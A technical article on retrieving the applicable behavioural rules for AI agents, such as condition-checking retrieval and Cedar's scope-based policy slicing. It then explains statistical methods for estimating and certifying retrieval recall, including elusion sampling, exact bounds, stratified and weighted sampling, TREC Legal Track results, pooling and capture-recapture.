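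Builders can avoid relying on the agent to choose rules. *Authoring Agent Skills* says that calling a skill by name always runs it, whereas automatic invocation is probabilistic. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes surrounding software that activates a skill according to preset triggers. If all the rules apply to every task, selection is unnecessary. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers put a complete set of behavioural rules in the prompt for this reason.

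### A model that checks every rule

The third design does not search at all. A language model goes through the store and judges, for each rule, whether the situation meets its condition. Sun and colleagues built such a system, called task-aligned retrieval or TAG. It first converts a policy document into rules in five steps:

1. A model marks every passage that requires, forbids, recommends or permits something.
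2. The model splits compound passages until each part has one condition and one action.
3. It rewrites each part so that the condition is checkable and the action is concrete. A condition such as "the text is biased", for instance, becomes one about an opinion stated in the author's own voice without attribution.
4. It compares rules on related subjects, merges duplicates and flags conflicts.
5. An ordinary program checks that each rule matches its source text and that every marked passage has produced a rule.

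The system then asks a model for a yes or no on each rule, one at a time. A final model does the task using only the actions of the rules that got a yes.

This design has no cutoff, so it can return any number of rules. But it can lose a rule during extraction, and no later step can recover it. If a marked passage has no rule at step 5, the system tries once more to write one and drops the passage if that fails. The program checks only the passages marked in step 1, so it cannot detect any that the model overlooked there. Sun and colleagues report coverage above 94 percent for the Wikipedia policy, but this figure covers only the marked passages, not the full policy. To measure the loss, an evaluator would have to compare the extracted rules with the original document.

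The checker can also wrongly reject a rule. Its instructions are to answer no when a condition is ambiguous, when the input lacks the necessary information, and in all "borderline or uncertain cases". This keeps the selected set small but lowers recall. The customer with the bulging laptop never mentioned a battery, so a checker with these instructions might well decide that the battery condition was not clearly met. For a prohibition with serious consequences, it seems better for the checker to return the rule when in doubt, so that the agent can ask the customer or refuse to send the label.

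Sun and colleagues compared TAG with the alternatives on 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged as biased. The figures are the percentages of sentences each system fixed, as judged by a language model.

| Rules in the prompt | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 6.5 |
| Similarity search, best cutoff | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| All extracted rules | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| TAG | 68.2 | 64.5 |

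With DeepSeek-V4, TAG's lead over loading all the rules is about five sentences out of 107. Two people who judged the outputs for 40 of the sentences ranked the methods in the same order, with 92.4 percent fixed for TAG, 85.0 percent for all rules and 65.0 percent for similarity search. TAG's advantage over similarity search was statistically significant, but its advantage over loading all the rules was not. So there is fairly good evidence that checking conditions beats similarity search, but only weak evidence that it beats loading every rule from a store of little more than a hundred.

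TAG differs from ordinary similarity search by selecting rules instead of passages and by checking conditions instead of measuring similarity. To separate the effects of these two differences, Sun and colleagues tested all four combinations with Qwen3-30B. The results are again percentages of sentences fixed.

| | Similarity | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| Extracted rules | 54.2 | 64.5 |

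Checking conditions helped more than extracting rules did. With extracted rules, the condition check added 10.3 points over similarity search, though part of that gain could come from returning more rules (32.6 per sentence, compared with 21). With passages, both methods returned between 20 and 22, and the condition check still added 6.5 points.

None of these figures measures recall. Sun and colleagues did not have people label which rules applied to each sentence, so nobody knows how many applicable rules the checker rejected. Their test on basketball contracts shows that a task score can reveal little about recall. The model had to decide whether transactions were legal under the league's agreement with its players. DeepSeek-V4 gave fully correct answers to 44.2 percent of the problems with TAG and to 42.9 percent with no rules at all, which means zero recall.

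Checking every rule also takes a lot of computation. A store of 1,000 rules needs 1,000 judgements for each decision, and more if the system repeats the check during the conversation. Builders can reduce the number of judgements by pruning the store first, as Parlant does, but any rule removed by pruning is never checked.

### Indexing by declared scope

For some kinds of rules, software can select a subset that is proven to include every applicable rule. The clearest example comes from access control, where programs decide which users may do what. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language for such policies that Amazon uses in its products. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids something. Its scope can name a user or group, an action and a resource such as a file, and the policy can also have further conditions.

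In one Cedar example, a to-do list application has a general policy that permits any user to create a list and another that forbids interns from doing so. When an intern called Aaron tries to create a list, both policies apply, and in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission. A system that retrieved only the general policy would let Aaron create the list. This is the same kind of error as sending the postal label because the battery rule is missing.

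Cedar avoids the error by indexing policies under the users and resources named in their scopes, a technique called policy slicing. For Aaron's request, it looks up the policies that name Aaron or any group Aaron belongs to, and does the same for the resource. It always includes policies that name no one in particular. Cedar then evaluates the conditions of every policy it found.

This selection cannot lose an applicable policy, because a policy applies only if its scope matches the request and its conditions hold. In the notation of the previous section, every policy in A(x) is also in the selected set S(x), so recall is 100 percent for every request and no sample is needed to estimate it. Cutler and colleagues state that the decision is the same as if Cedar had considered all the policies. In their tests, slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

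The guarantee has limits. Cutler and colleagues proved Cedar's properties for a formal model of the language and used extensive random testing to check that the actual program behaves like the model. The proof also takes the policies and records as given, so if nobody has registered Aaron as an intern, the prohibition does not match. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the system also ignores any selected policy that produces an error during evaluation, which could include a prohibition. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance.

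Rules written in ordinary language rarely have a declared scope, but builders can add one. The shop could tag its battery rule with an action (issuing a shipping label) and a product type (anything with a lithium battery). Its catalogue lists which products have batteries, and the software can detect when the agent is about to issue a label. The system would then retrieve the rule for every laptop return, whatever words the customer used. A model would still have to judge whether the battery might be damaged.

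This works only if the tags are never narrower than the rule. If someone tagged the battery rule "laptops" and forgot about electric scooters, the index would miss the rule for every scooter, and the proof would not help because it covers only the tags. However, people can check the tags for all 1,000 rules once and repeat the check after each change. Broad tags lower precision because they bring in many rules that do not apply.

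Even if a filter keeps every applicable rule, a later cutoff can remove some of them. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns rules from an agent's past mistakes and tags each rule about tool use with the tools it covers. The system first removes rules for unavailable tools, which is safe if the tags are right. It then ranks the remaining rules by similarity and keeps the top k, which can remove a rule that applies. Gao and colleagues report that the rules generally improved accuracy on tool-use tasks, but accuracy does not measure how many applicable rules the ranking removed.

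Scope tags are least useful for rules that depend on judgement, such as whether a user is in distress or intends to cause harm. No database field records these facts, so a tag that never wrongly excluded such a rule would have to cover almost every conversation. These rules are common in the behavioural policies that AI developers write for their own models, but none of the experiments described here tested such a policy. They used Wikipedia's neutrality policy, a Python style guide, basketball contracts, a fictional bank, tool-use problems and access rules for software. The 28 to 62 percent recall measured for the fictional bank is therefore weak evidence of how often a developer's system would find the right behavioural rule, and the developer would have to measure that on its own policies and conversations.

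## Estimating recall from a random sample

Suppose the electronics shop wants to measure its retriever's recall over one month. There were 10,000 situations that month and the shop has 1,000 rules, which makes 10 million situation-rule pairs. The retriever returned 20 rules for each situation, or 200,000 pairs in total, and left out the other 9.8 million. The shop has labelled all the returned pairs and found that the rule applies in 30,000 of them. Labelling the remaining pairs at ten seconds each would take more than 27,000 hours, so the shop has to use a random sample to estimate how many of them contain a rule that applies. The calculations below assume that every label is correct.

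### The direct method and the elusion method

In the direct method, the shop draws pairs at random from all 10 million and labels them without knowing which ones the retriever returned. It discards the pairs that don't apply. If a pairs in the sample apply and the retriever returned r of those, the estimate is

recall ≈ r / a.

Most of the labels only show that a pair doesn't apply. If true recall were 90 percent, about 33,300 of the 10 million pairs would apply, or one in 300. A sample of 3,000 pairs would contain about ten applicable ones. If the retriever had returned nine of those, estimated recall would be 90 percent, but the estimate would be based on only ten pairs.

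The elusion method uses what the shop already knows about the returned pairs and samples only the unreturned set. If T returned pairs apply, the unreturned set has N pairs, and m of the n sampled pairs turn out to apply, then

recall ≈ T / (T + N × m/n).

Suppose the shop labels 3,000 unreturned pairs and finds one that applies. Each sampled pair stands for about 3,267 unreturned pairs, so the shop estimates that the retriever missed about 3,267 applicable pairs. Estimated recall is then 30,000 / 33,267, or 90 percent.

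A low elusion percentage seems to have misled the judge in a 2013 lawsuit over Biomet hip implants, according to The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of guidelines for validating document reviews. The judge heard that 0.55 to 1.33 percent of the documents excluded by a keyword search were relevant, and concluded that searching them further would turn up comparatively few relevant ones. But those percentages amounted to 85,800 to 207,480 documents, out of an estimated 267,150 to 481,650 relevant ones in the whole collection.

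Some evaluators estimate the total number of relevant items from an earlier prevalence sample instead of counting the relevant items that the search returned. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with 500,000 documents, where an initial sample suggested that about 10,000 were relevant. Reviewers then found 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The article estimates recall at 67 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 41 to 83 percent. This interval treats the 10,000 as exact, but that figure is also a sample estimate. If the true total were 8,000, the same calculation would give an interval from 26 to 79 percent.

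Both methods also need a fixed definition of "returned". In a system that prunes the store and then checks conditions, a rule might count as returned when it survives the pruning or only when it reaches the prompt. *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in e-discovery, where it traces the many competing recall formulas, and some logically impossible estimates, to conflicting assumptions about what counts as a system's prediction. For the shop, a rule counts as returned if it reached the prompt.

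### What a sample with no misses shows

If none of the 3,000 sampled pairs applies, the formula gives a recall of 100 percent. The sample doesn't justify that figure, because it could easily include none of a few thousand missed pairs among 9.8 million. The shop needs a lower bound on recall, which it can calculate from an upper bound on elusion.

If the true elusion is e, each sampled pair has a probability of 1 − e of not applying, and all 3,000 fail to apply with probability (1 − e)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls as e rises. The upper bound is the value of e at which a result this good would happen only 5 percent of the time:

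(1 − e)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e = 0.0998 percent.

At that elusion rate, the retriever would have missed about 9,780 applicable pairs, and recall would be 30,000 / 39,780, or about 75 percent. So after 3,000 labels without a miss, the shop can say with 95 percent confidence only that recall is at least 75 percent.

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. When a sample of n items contains no misses, the 95 percent upper bound on elusion is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here that is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent.

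When the sample does contain misses, the bound is the value of e at which m or fewer misses would occur only 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to m.

Oard and Webber give this as one half of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015), a post on a legal search blog, recommends converting the interval to recall in the way shown above, by adding the largest plausible number of misses to the denominator. For the shop's 3,000 labels, the results are:

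| Misses found | Estimated recall | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 82% | 59% |
| 3 | 75% | 54% |

One miss lowers the estimate by ten points and the bound by nine, so the label on a single doubtful pair can change the result substantially.

"95 percent confidence" describes the procedure, not this particular retriever. If the shop drew many samples and calculated a bound from each, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be at or below the true recall. The bounds here are one-sided because the shop wants to rule out low recall and would not mind if recall were higher than it thought. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so with no misses its lower end would be 71 percent instead of 75.

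### How many labels a target needs

To certify a recall target, the shop can run the same calculation backwards. For 95 percent recall, the retriever may miss at most 30,000/0.95 − 30,000, or 1,579 pairs. That is an elusion of 0.0161 percent. The shop then needs a sample large enough that finding no misses at that elusion would have a probability of 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000161), or about 18,600 labels.

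| Recall target | Most pairs the retriever may miss | Labels needed if none is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| 90% | 3,333 | 8,800 |
| 95% | 1,579 | 18,600 |
| 99% | 303 | 96,900 |

The direct method needs about as many labelled pairs. If recall were only 95 percent, the chance that the retriever had returned all of 59 randomly chosen applicable pairs would be just under 5 percent. So 59 applicable pairs with no miss are enough for the certificate, but at this prevalence the shop would have to label about 18,700 random pairs to find them. The elusion method saves little labelling here because nearly all the pairs are unreturned. The direct method also doesn't require the shop to label the returned pairs first, and the shop can use the same sample to score several retrievers, provided nobody has tuned them on it.

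These numbers are much larger than the sample sizes that lawyers often quote. As Ahmadia and colleagues point out, estimating recall within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 385 relevant documents in the sample, though many people take 385 to be the size of the whole sample. Dimm rounds this to 400 in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* and divides by prevalence to get the total sample size. At a prevalence of 1 percent, someone would have to read 40,000 documents. If the shop's true recall were 90 percent, it would have to label 120,000 pairs.

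Another common sample size is 2,399, which Oard and Webber explain guarantees a 95 percent interval no wider than 2 percentage points either way, whatever proportion it estimates. This guarantee is of little use for estimating elusion in a large store. Two percent of the shop's unreturned set is 196,000 pairs, more than six times the number that the retriever correctly returned. If none of the 2,399 labeled pairs were misses, the lower bound on recall would be 71 percent.

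The right sample size depends on how much the search has found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* compares two reviews that each left 100,000 documents unread. In each, a sample of 383 unread documents contained five relevant ones, which suggests that the review missed between 400 and 3,000. Estimated recall is between 91 and 99 percent for the review that found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57 and 91 percent for the one that found only 4,000.

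Even 18,600 labels may not be enough in practice, because a good retriever can fail a test that permits no misses. If the shop's true recall were 99 percent, the retriever would have missed about 303 pairs, and a sample of 18,600 would include at least one of them 44 percent of the time. At a true recall of 97 percent, the retriever would fail 83 percent of the time. Dimm found the same problem with a test for at least 70 percent recall, which a document review is more likely to fail than pass unless its true recall is above 94 percent.

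The shop can allow some misses if it takes a larger sample. The table shows three tests for 95 percent recall. A retriever with exactly 95 percent recall would pass each test 5 percent of the time.

| Misses allowed | Labels | Chance that a retriever with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,600 | 56% |
| 1 | 29,400 | 77% |
| 3 | 48,100 | 94% |

The shop has to choose one of these tests before it sees any labels. If it starts with the smallest and moves to the next each time the retriever fails, the total chance of passing a retriever with only 95 percent recall rises above 5 percent.

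### When both counts come from samples

So far we have assumed the shop knows exactly how many returned pairs apply. That assumption is often realistic in a lawsuit, because lawyers tend to read every document before handing it over. A policy system has no such step, and labelling all 200,000 returned pairs would take far more work than labelling the elusion sample, so the shop would probably sample them too.

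Suppose the shop labels 400 returned pairs and finds that 60 apply. It would then estimate that 15 percent of the 200,000 returned pairs apply, or 30,000, but the true number could be as low as 23,300. To keep the total chance of error at 5 percent, the shop can allow 2.5 percent for each of the two samples and combine the worst cases. With no misses among 3,000 unreturned pairs, this gives a lower bound on recall of 66 percent. Labelling 4,000 returned pairs instead of 400 would raise the bound to about 70 percent.

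This combination is safe but pessimistic, since the two samples are unlikely to both be badly wrong in the unfavourable direction. Ignoring one source of error is worse. Dimm describes earlier proposals to estimate the numerator and denominator of recall from 385 documents each, as if the resulting recall estimate would also be accurate to 5 percentage points. In a simulation by Grossman and Cormack with 1 percent prevalence, estimates from 770 documents in total were off by 25 percentage points or more.

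The ratio also tends to be too high in small samples. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that returned 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a true recall of 25 percent. The evaluator sampled 100 of the returned documents and 100 of the 100,000 unreturned ones. The average estimate over all possible samples was 31 percent, because samples with few missed relevant documents raise the estimate more than samples with many lower it. A sample with none gives an estimate of 100 percent.

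As Webber notes, this gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to take a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss. If the shop's retriever found only half of the applicable pairs, a labelled sample of 100 unreturned pairs would contain no misses 74 percent of the time. The shop could then report an estimated recall of 100 percent. Reporting the lower bound removes this incentive, because with 100 labels and no misses the bound would be only about 9 percent.

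People often calculate the margin of error for a recall estimate with the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts the same amount. This works badly when misses are rare. If the sample contains no misses, the calculated margin is zero, so the result is 100 percent recall with no uncertainty. In one case from the US government's 2009 document-search trials, the approximation produced an interval from 49 to 107 percent.

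Webber compared nine ways of calculating a recall interval in simulated searches. In a set-up modelled on e-discovery, with large collections and few relevant documents, nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true recall only 86 percent of the time. A simpler method, which treats the relevant documents in both samples as one random sample, managed 70 percent. The method that Webber recommends has four steps:

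1. For the returned set, it calculates how plausible each possible number of relevant documents is, given the sample. It starts from a standard assumption (a beta-binomial prior with both parameters set to 0.5) that has little influence once the sample contains a reasonable number of relevant and irrelevant documents.
2. It does the same for the unreturned set.
3. It draws 40,000 pairs of numbers, one from each of these two distributions, and calculates recall for each pair.
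4. It sorts the results and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent.

These intervals contained the true recall 95 percent of the time on average. In the e-discovery set-up, they averaged 28 percentage points wide, even though the mean sample had about 3,200 unreturned documents. In the cases Webber examined, using about a fifth of the labels on the returned set and the rest on the unreturned set came reasonably close to giving the narrowest interval. An evaluator who knows where misses are likely can get a narrower interval by sampling more heavily there.

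Webber's method suits a report of how well a retriever probably does, but is less suited to certification because its 95 percent is an average over many simulated searches. If the shop finds no misses in its 3,000 labels, and the 30,000 is again known exactly, a one-sided version gives a lower bound of about 83 percent instead of 75. The extra eight points come from the method's starting assumption, which gives a lot of weight to very low elusion. If true recall were 80 percent, the shop would find no misses in 10 percent of samples and would wrongly report at least 83 percent each time, which is twice the error rate it intended. Webber tested only two-sided intervals, and advises using an exact method when someone needs a guaranteed minimum.

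### Labelling whole situations

A labeller has to read the conversation before judging whether a rule applies. If the shop draws 3,000 pairs at random, they will come from about 2,600 different situations, so the labeller will read most of those conversations to judge just one rule each. Drawing 100 situations and labelling all 1,000 rules for each may be more practical. The labeller then has 100,000 labels to assign but only 100 conversations to read, and someone who knows the store can dismiss many of the rules at a glance. The shop can also use these labels to estimate the complete-set rate, which it can't do with a random sample of pairs because such a sample almost never includes all the applicable rules for one situation.

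Misses can cluster in the same situations, so pairs from one situation are not independent. If each of the 100 situations has three applicable rules, the resulting 300 applicable pairs contain less information about recall than 300 pairs from 300 separate situations would.

The design effect measures this loss. For groups of equal size m, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × c,

where c is the correlation between the results for two pairs in the same group. If c is 0, the pairs are independent. If c is 1, the retriever always finds either all or none of the rules in a group, so each group counts as one observation. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The 300 pairs then carry as much information as 300/1.6, or about 188, independent ones.

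With a correlation of 0.3, a retriever that misses 10 percent of applicable pairs overall has a 37 percent chance of missing another applicable rule in a situation where it has already missed one. At 90 percent recall, this clustering would widen the 95 percent margin of error from about 3.4 points to 4.3.

Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If 50 of the situations had one applicable rule and the other 50 had five, there would still be 300 pairs, but most would belong to groups of five. The shop would therefore have to replace m with the group size that an average pair belongs to, which is 4.3. The design effect would rise to 2.0, and the sample would give only as much precision as 150 independent pairs.

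The shop won't know the correlation in advance, but it can calculate the uncertainty from the situations themselves. If situation i has aᵢ applicable rules, the retriever returned rᵢ of them and pooled recall is R, then with s situations in the sample the variance of R is approximately

s / (s − 1) × Σ(rᵢ − R aᵢ)² / (Σaᵢ)².

When misses cluster, the system retrieves far fewer rules in a few situations than average recall would predict, and squaring those shortfalls increases the variance. Like other normal approximations, this formula fails when there are no misses in the sample, because every term is then zero.

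In that case, the shop can count situations instead of pairs. If the retriever returned every applicable rule in all 100 situations, the exact bound gives 95 percent confidence that it does so in at least 97 percent of situations where at least one rule applies. This holds however strongly misses cluster within a situation. Average recall per situation is then also at least 97 percent, because recall is 100 percent in each situation where the retriever returns every applicable rule. Pooled recall could be lower, because the remaining situations might have far more applicable rules than the rest.

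Labelling more rules per situation can't make up for having too few situations. Suppose all the retriever's misses occur in 1 percent of situations. A random sample of 100 situations has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, however many rules the shop labels in each. Situations from the same conversation also tend to be similar, so the shop should either take only one from each conversation or treat the conversation as the group.

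To certify a complete-set rate of 95 percent, and therefore an average recall per situation of at least 95 percent, the shop needs 59 situations that each have at least one applicable rule, and the system must miss none of those rules. Labelling every rule for these situations takes 59,000 labels, about three times the 18,600 needed to certify 95 percent pooled recall from random pairs. But to label the random pairs, someone would have to read about 8,400 situations.

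## Sampling when applicable rules are rare

When few pairs apply, most random labels go to pairs that don't apply, which provide no information about recall. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a case study in which an expert had labelled 1,000 random documents. Only 73 were relevant, and the 95 percent intervals for the recall of the two products under test were 16 and 23 percentage points wide. At the shop, where about one pair in 300 applies, finding 73 applicable pairs would take around 22,000 random labels.

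The shop can find more applicable pairs per label by sampling more heavily where they are likely to be. It then has to correct its estimates for the uneven sampling, and for some sampling methods no full correction exists.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the unreturned pairs into groups before anyone labels them, then draws a separate random sample from each group. If group s has Nₛ pairs, and mₛ of its nₛ labels turn out to be misses, then

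missed pairs ≈ Σ Nₛ × mₛ / nₛ.

The shop could have a second, cheap model score all 9.8 million unreturned pairs for how likely the rule is to apply. Suppose it puts the 50,000 highest-scoring pairs in one group, labels 1,000 of them, and finds 20 misses. It then labels 2,000 of the other 9.75 million and finds none. The estimated number of missed pairs is 50,000 × 20/1,000, or 1,000, so estimated recall is 30,000/31,000, or 97 percent. If those 1,000 were the only misses, a simple random sample of 3,000 unreturned pairs would have had a 74 percent chance of finding none of them. The shop can also examine the 20 misses it found.

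The lower bound on recall is much lower than the estimate. After 2,000 labels without a miss, the large group could contain up to about 14,600 misses at 95 percent confidence. Even if the high-scoring group contained exactly 1,000 misses, recall could be as low as 30,000/45,600, or 66 percent. Allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error in each group lowers the bound to about 61 percent. A simple random sample of 3,000 with no misses gave a bound of 75 percent, because all 3,000 labels counted towards the whole unreturned set.

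How much stratification improves the estimate depends on how many of the misses get a high score. Suppose the retriever missed 2,000 pairs, and the shop divides its labels between the two groups in the way that makes the estimate most precise. (For rare misses, that means roughly in proportion to the square root of a group's size times its number of misses.)

| Share of misses in the high-scoring group | Simple random labels that one stratified label replaces |
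|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 35 |

The shop doesn't know this share in advance and could learn it only by finding the misses in the other 9.75 million pairs. Oard and Webber give a more modest example, a search that found half of the relevant documents in a collection of 500,000. Sampling the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately, with a tenth of the labels on the retrieved ones, took about 1,360 labels to estimate the number of relevant documents as precisely as a simple random sample of 2,400.

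To improve the guarantee without more labels, the shop has to shrink the large group, which scope tags like those described earlier could do. If the tags rule out 9 million of the 9.75 million pairs, for instance because the rule is about shipping and the agent isn't sending anything, the shop doesn't need to sample them. If it labels 2,000 of the remaining 750,000 and finds no misses, the lower bound on recall rises from 61 to 91 percent, provided the tags are correct.

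### Weights for unequal chances

Instead of forming two groups, the shop could use the scores to give every pair its own chance of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by weighting each sampled miss by the inverse of its chance πᵢ:

missed pairs ≈ Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the misses in the sample.

A missed pair with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 when it is selected, so on average it counts as one. The same is true of every missed pair, so the estimated total is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every pair has some chance of selection.

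Poor scores do make the estimate erratic, because they give some missed pairs very small chances of being sampled and therefore very large weights. In the stratified example, a miss from the high-scoring group has a weight of 50 and a miss from the large group has a weight of 4,875. One miss among the 2,000 labels from the large group, whether real or a labeling error, would have raised the estimated total from 1,000 to 5,875 and lowered estimated recall from 97 to 84 percent.

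In document review, labels from a weighted sample can serve other purposes too. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) notes that some review methods include random selection so that the same labels train the software, estimate recall and get the documents reviewed. The software learns less from these documents than from the ones it would have chosen itself, but that loss can be tolerable. Cormack and Grossman trained a classifier of their own design on a weighted sample of 2,000 labels, and it roughly matched a commercial generative-AI tool on the 45,004 documents in the case study.

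### How the TREC Legal Track sampled

The largest public trials of these methods took place in the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme for testing search technology. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a task in which eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron. Each team could take on up to four of seven document requests.

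The organisers grouped the emails for each request by which teams had submitted them. With four teams, there are 16 possible groups, from emails that all four submitted to emails that none did. The group of emails that no team submitted was by far the largest, and the organisers sampled it at a much lower rate than the others. For a request about "prepay transactions", they sampled 1,927 of the 562,971 emails in that group and 802 of the other 6,063.

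Only one of the 1,927 emails was relevant, but it represented 292 of the estimated 1,524 relevant emails in the collection. The best team, from the University of Waterloo, had an estimated recall of 78 percent. Without this email, the estimate would have been 96 percent. The published interval, from 48 to 100 percent, reflects how much the estimate depended on that email.

For a request about financial forecasts, the assessors could judge 2,141 sampled emails that no team had submitted, and none was relevant. The published interval for the total number of relevant emails is narrow, from 1,550 to 1,820, because the normal approximation adds no margin for the emails that no team submitted. The exact method from the previous section allows for about 780 more relevant emails. Waterloo's recall could then have been 59 percent, below its estimate of 86.5 percent and the published lower limit of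 76.5 percent. Hedin and colleagues listed sampling such rare items among the problems they still had to solve.

Another task that year used a separate chance for each document. The collection had 6.9 million scanned documents from tobacco companies, and the organisers expected to label 2,500 per request. They set the chance of selecting a document at

p = min(1, 1/5,000 + C/rank),

where rank is the best position that any search had given the document, and C, typically about 6, made the chances add up to 2,500. A document that some search ranked tenth had a 60 percent chance of selection, and one ranked thousandth had a chance of about 0.6 percent. The term 1/5,000 kept the chance above zero for documents that no search returned and limited their weights to 5,000.

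### Blind labels inside the review

Weights correct for how the shop chose its pairs, but a labeller who knows that the retriever rejected a pair may still demand stronger evidence before calling it a miss. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that this is typical of elusion tests. Reviewers have an incentive to mark few of the discarded documents relevant, since that raises recall, so they apply stricter criteria than in the main review, perhaps unconsciously. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer only when the questioner knew the answer.

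*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes two strategies for comparing the recall of TAR with the recall that an exhaustive manual review would have achieved. Both strategies embed blind labels in the review itself, assigned by people who don't know the earlier decision, so that TAR and manual review are judged against the same independent labels. The researchers demonstrated the strategies in litigation over the accounting practices that preceded the collapse of a major insurance company. This appears to be the Irish case that Harbison and colleagues describe, with more than 300 million documents and a testing budget of about €3 million.

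The shop could borrow both ideas. It would mix returned and unreturned pairs in one queue and hide which are which. For some situations, it would also have a model read all 1,000 rules, since that is the realistic alternative to a retriever. Suppose the blind labels mark 100 pairs as applicable, of which the retriever returned 85 and the model picked 80. A stricter labeller might have marked only 70 pairs and changed both recall figures, but the comparison would still be fair. Blinding doesn't make misses less rare, so the shop still needs to label enough unreturned pairs.

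### Pooling several retrievers

A cheaper approach is to run several retrievers, combine everything they return and label only that pool. The shop might add a keyword search and a model that checks conditions to its existing retriever. If the pool contains P applicable pairs and the shop's retriever returned T of them, then

recall ≤ T / P.

If the other methods find 1,000 applicable pairs that the shop's retriever missed, pooled recall is 30,000/31,000, or 97 percent. If every method had missed another 5,000 applicable pairs, pooled recall would still be 97 percent, but true recall would be 83 percent. Pairs outside the pool can't be labeled, so no weight can correct for them. Blair and Maron's recall figures were maximums for the same reason.

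Pooling works better for ranking retrievers than for measuring any one of them. Oard and Webber report that the pools in early TREC collections contained up to half of the relevant documents, yet comparisons between systems were fairly stable. A later retriever that contributed nothing to the pool is at a slight disadvantage, because nobody has labelled the relevant items that only it finds. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, says a small, fair set of judgments is always better than a larger one that may be biased.

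The organisers of the Enron trials also sampled emails that no team had submitted, so their results can be used to check how much a pool leaves out. Hedin and colleagues considered the results for six of the seven requests reliable. Their sampling tables imply that the pool missed between 17 and 19 percent of the relevant emails for four of these requests, and about 3 percent for a fifth, which was about football gambling. For the sixth, the sample found no relevant emails outside the pool. These shares are rough, because three of the four higher ones are based on samples with one to three relevant emails.

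A year earlier, the organisers had used the pool itself as the denominator for one task. As a safeguard, they added 100,000 random documents for each request that nobody had submitted (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008, *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*). An estimated 1.3 percent of these were relevant. Between 5.3 and 6.3 million documents were outside each pool, so at that rate about 70,000 to 80,000 of them would be relevant, nearly as many as the 82,000 relevant documents that the organisers estimated were inside the average pool. The 1.3 percent is very uncertain, because for each request it is about as accurate as an estimate from a handful of random labels.

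### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch has marks, then the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two retrievers. If retriever A finds a applicable pairs, retriever B finds b, and both find c of the same ones, then

applicable pairs ≈ a × b / c, and the recall of A ≈ c / b.

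This method needs labels only for pairs that a retriever returned, which are far more likely to apply than the rest. But it assumes that B is no more likely to find a pair that A found than one that A missed. Retrievers rarely satisfy this assumption, because a situation described in unusual words is hard for all of them.

Suppose the rule applies in 1,000 pairs. In 800 of them, the customer uses much the same words as the rule, and each retriever independently finds 90 percent of these pairs. In the other 200, the customer's wording differs from the rule's, as with the laptop that had "started to bulge", and neither retriever finds any.

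| | Retrievers with independent misses | Retrievers that both miss the same 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 720 | 720 |
| Found by B | 720 | 720 |
| Found by both | 518 | 648 |
| Estimated applicable pairs | 1,000 | 800 |
| Estimated recall of A | 72% | 90% |
| True recall of A | 72% | 72% |

The estimate in the right-hand column leaves out the 200 pairs that neither retriever found, so it overstates recall for both retrievers, and does so more when they are similar.

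The Enron data suggest that this happens in practice. Only Waterloo and the company Clearwell took part in a request about a class of accounting transactions. Capture-recapture with their results would give a recall of 73 percent for Waterloo, while the organisers' sample gave 67 percent. For a request about the destruction of documents, the overlap between the companies Applied Discovery and H5 would give a recall of 91 percent for H5 instead of 76 percent. The size of the error is uncertain because each comparison depends on only three relevant emails in the group that no team submitted.

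Retrievers can also have opposite strengths, for example if one is good at finding rules about products and the other at finding rules about conduct. Their results then overlap less than those of independent retrievers would, so the recall estimate is too low. With three or more retrievers, statisticians can model some of the dependence, but they still have to assume something about the pairs that every retriever missed.

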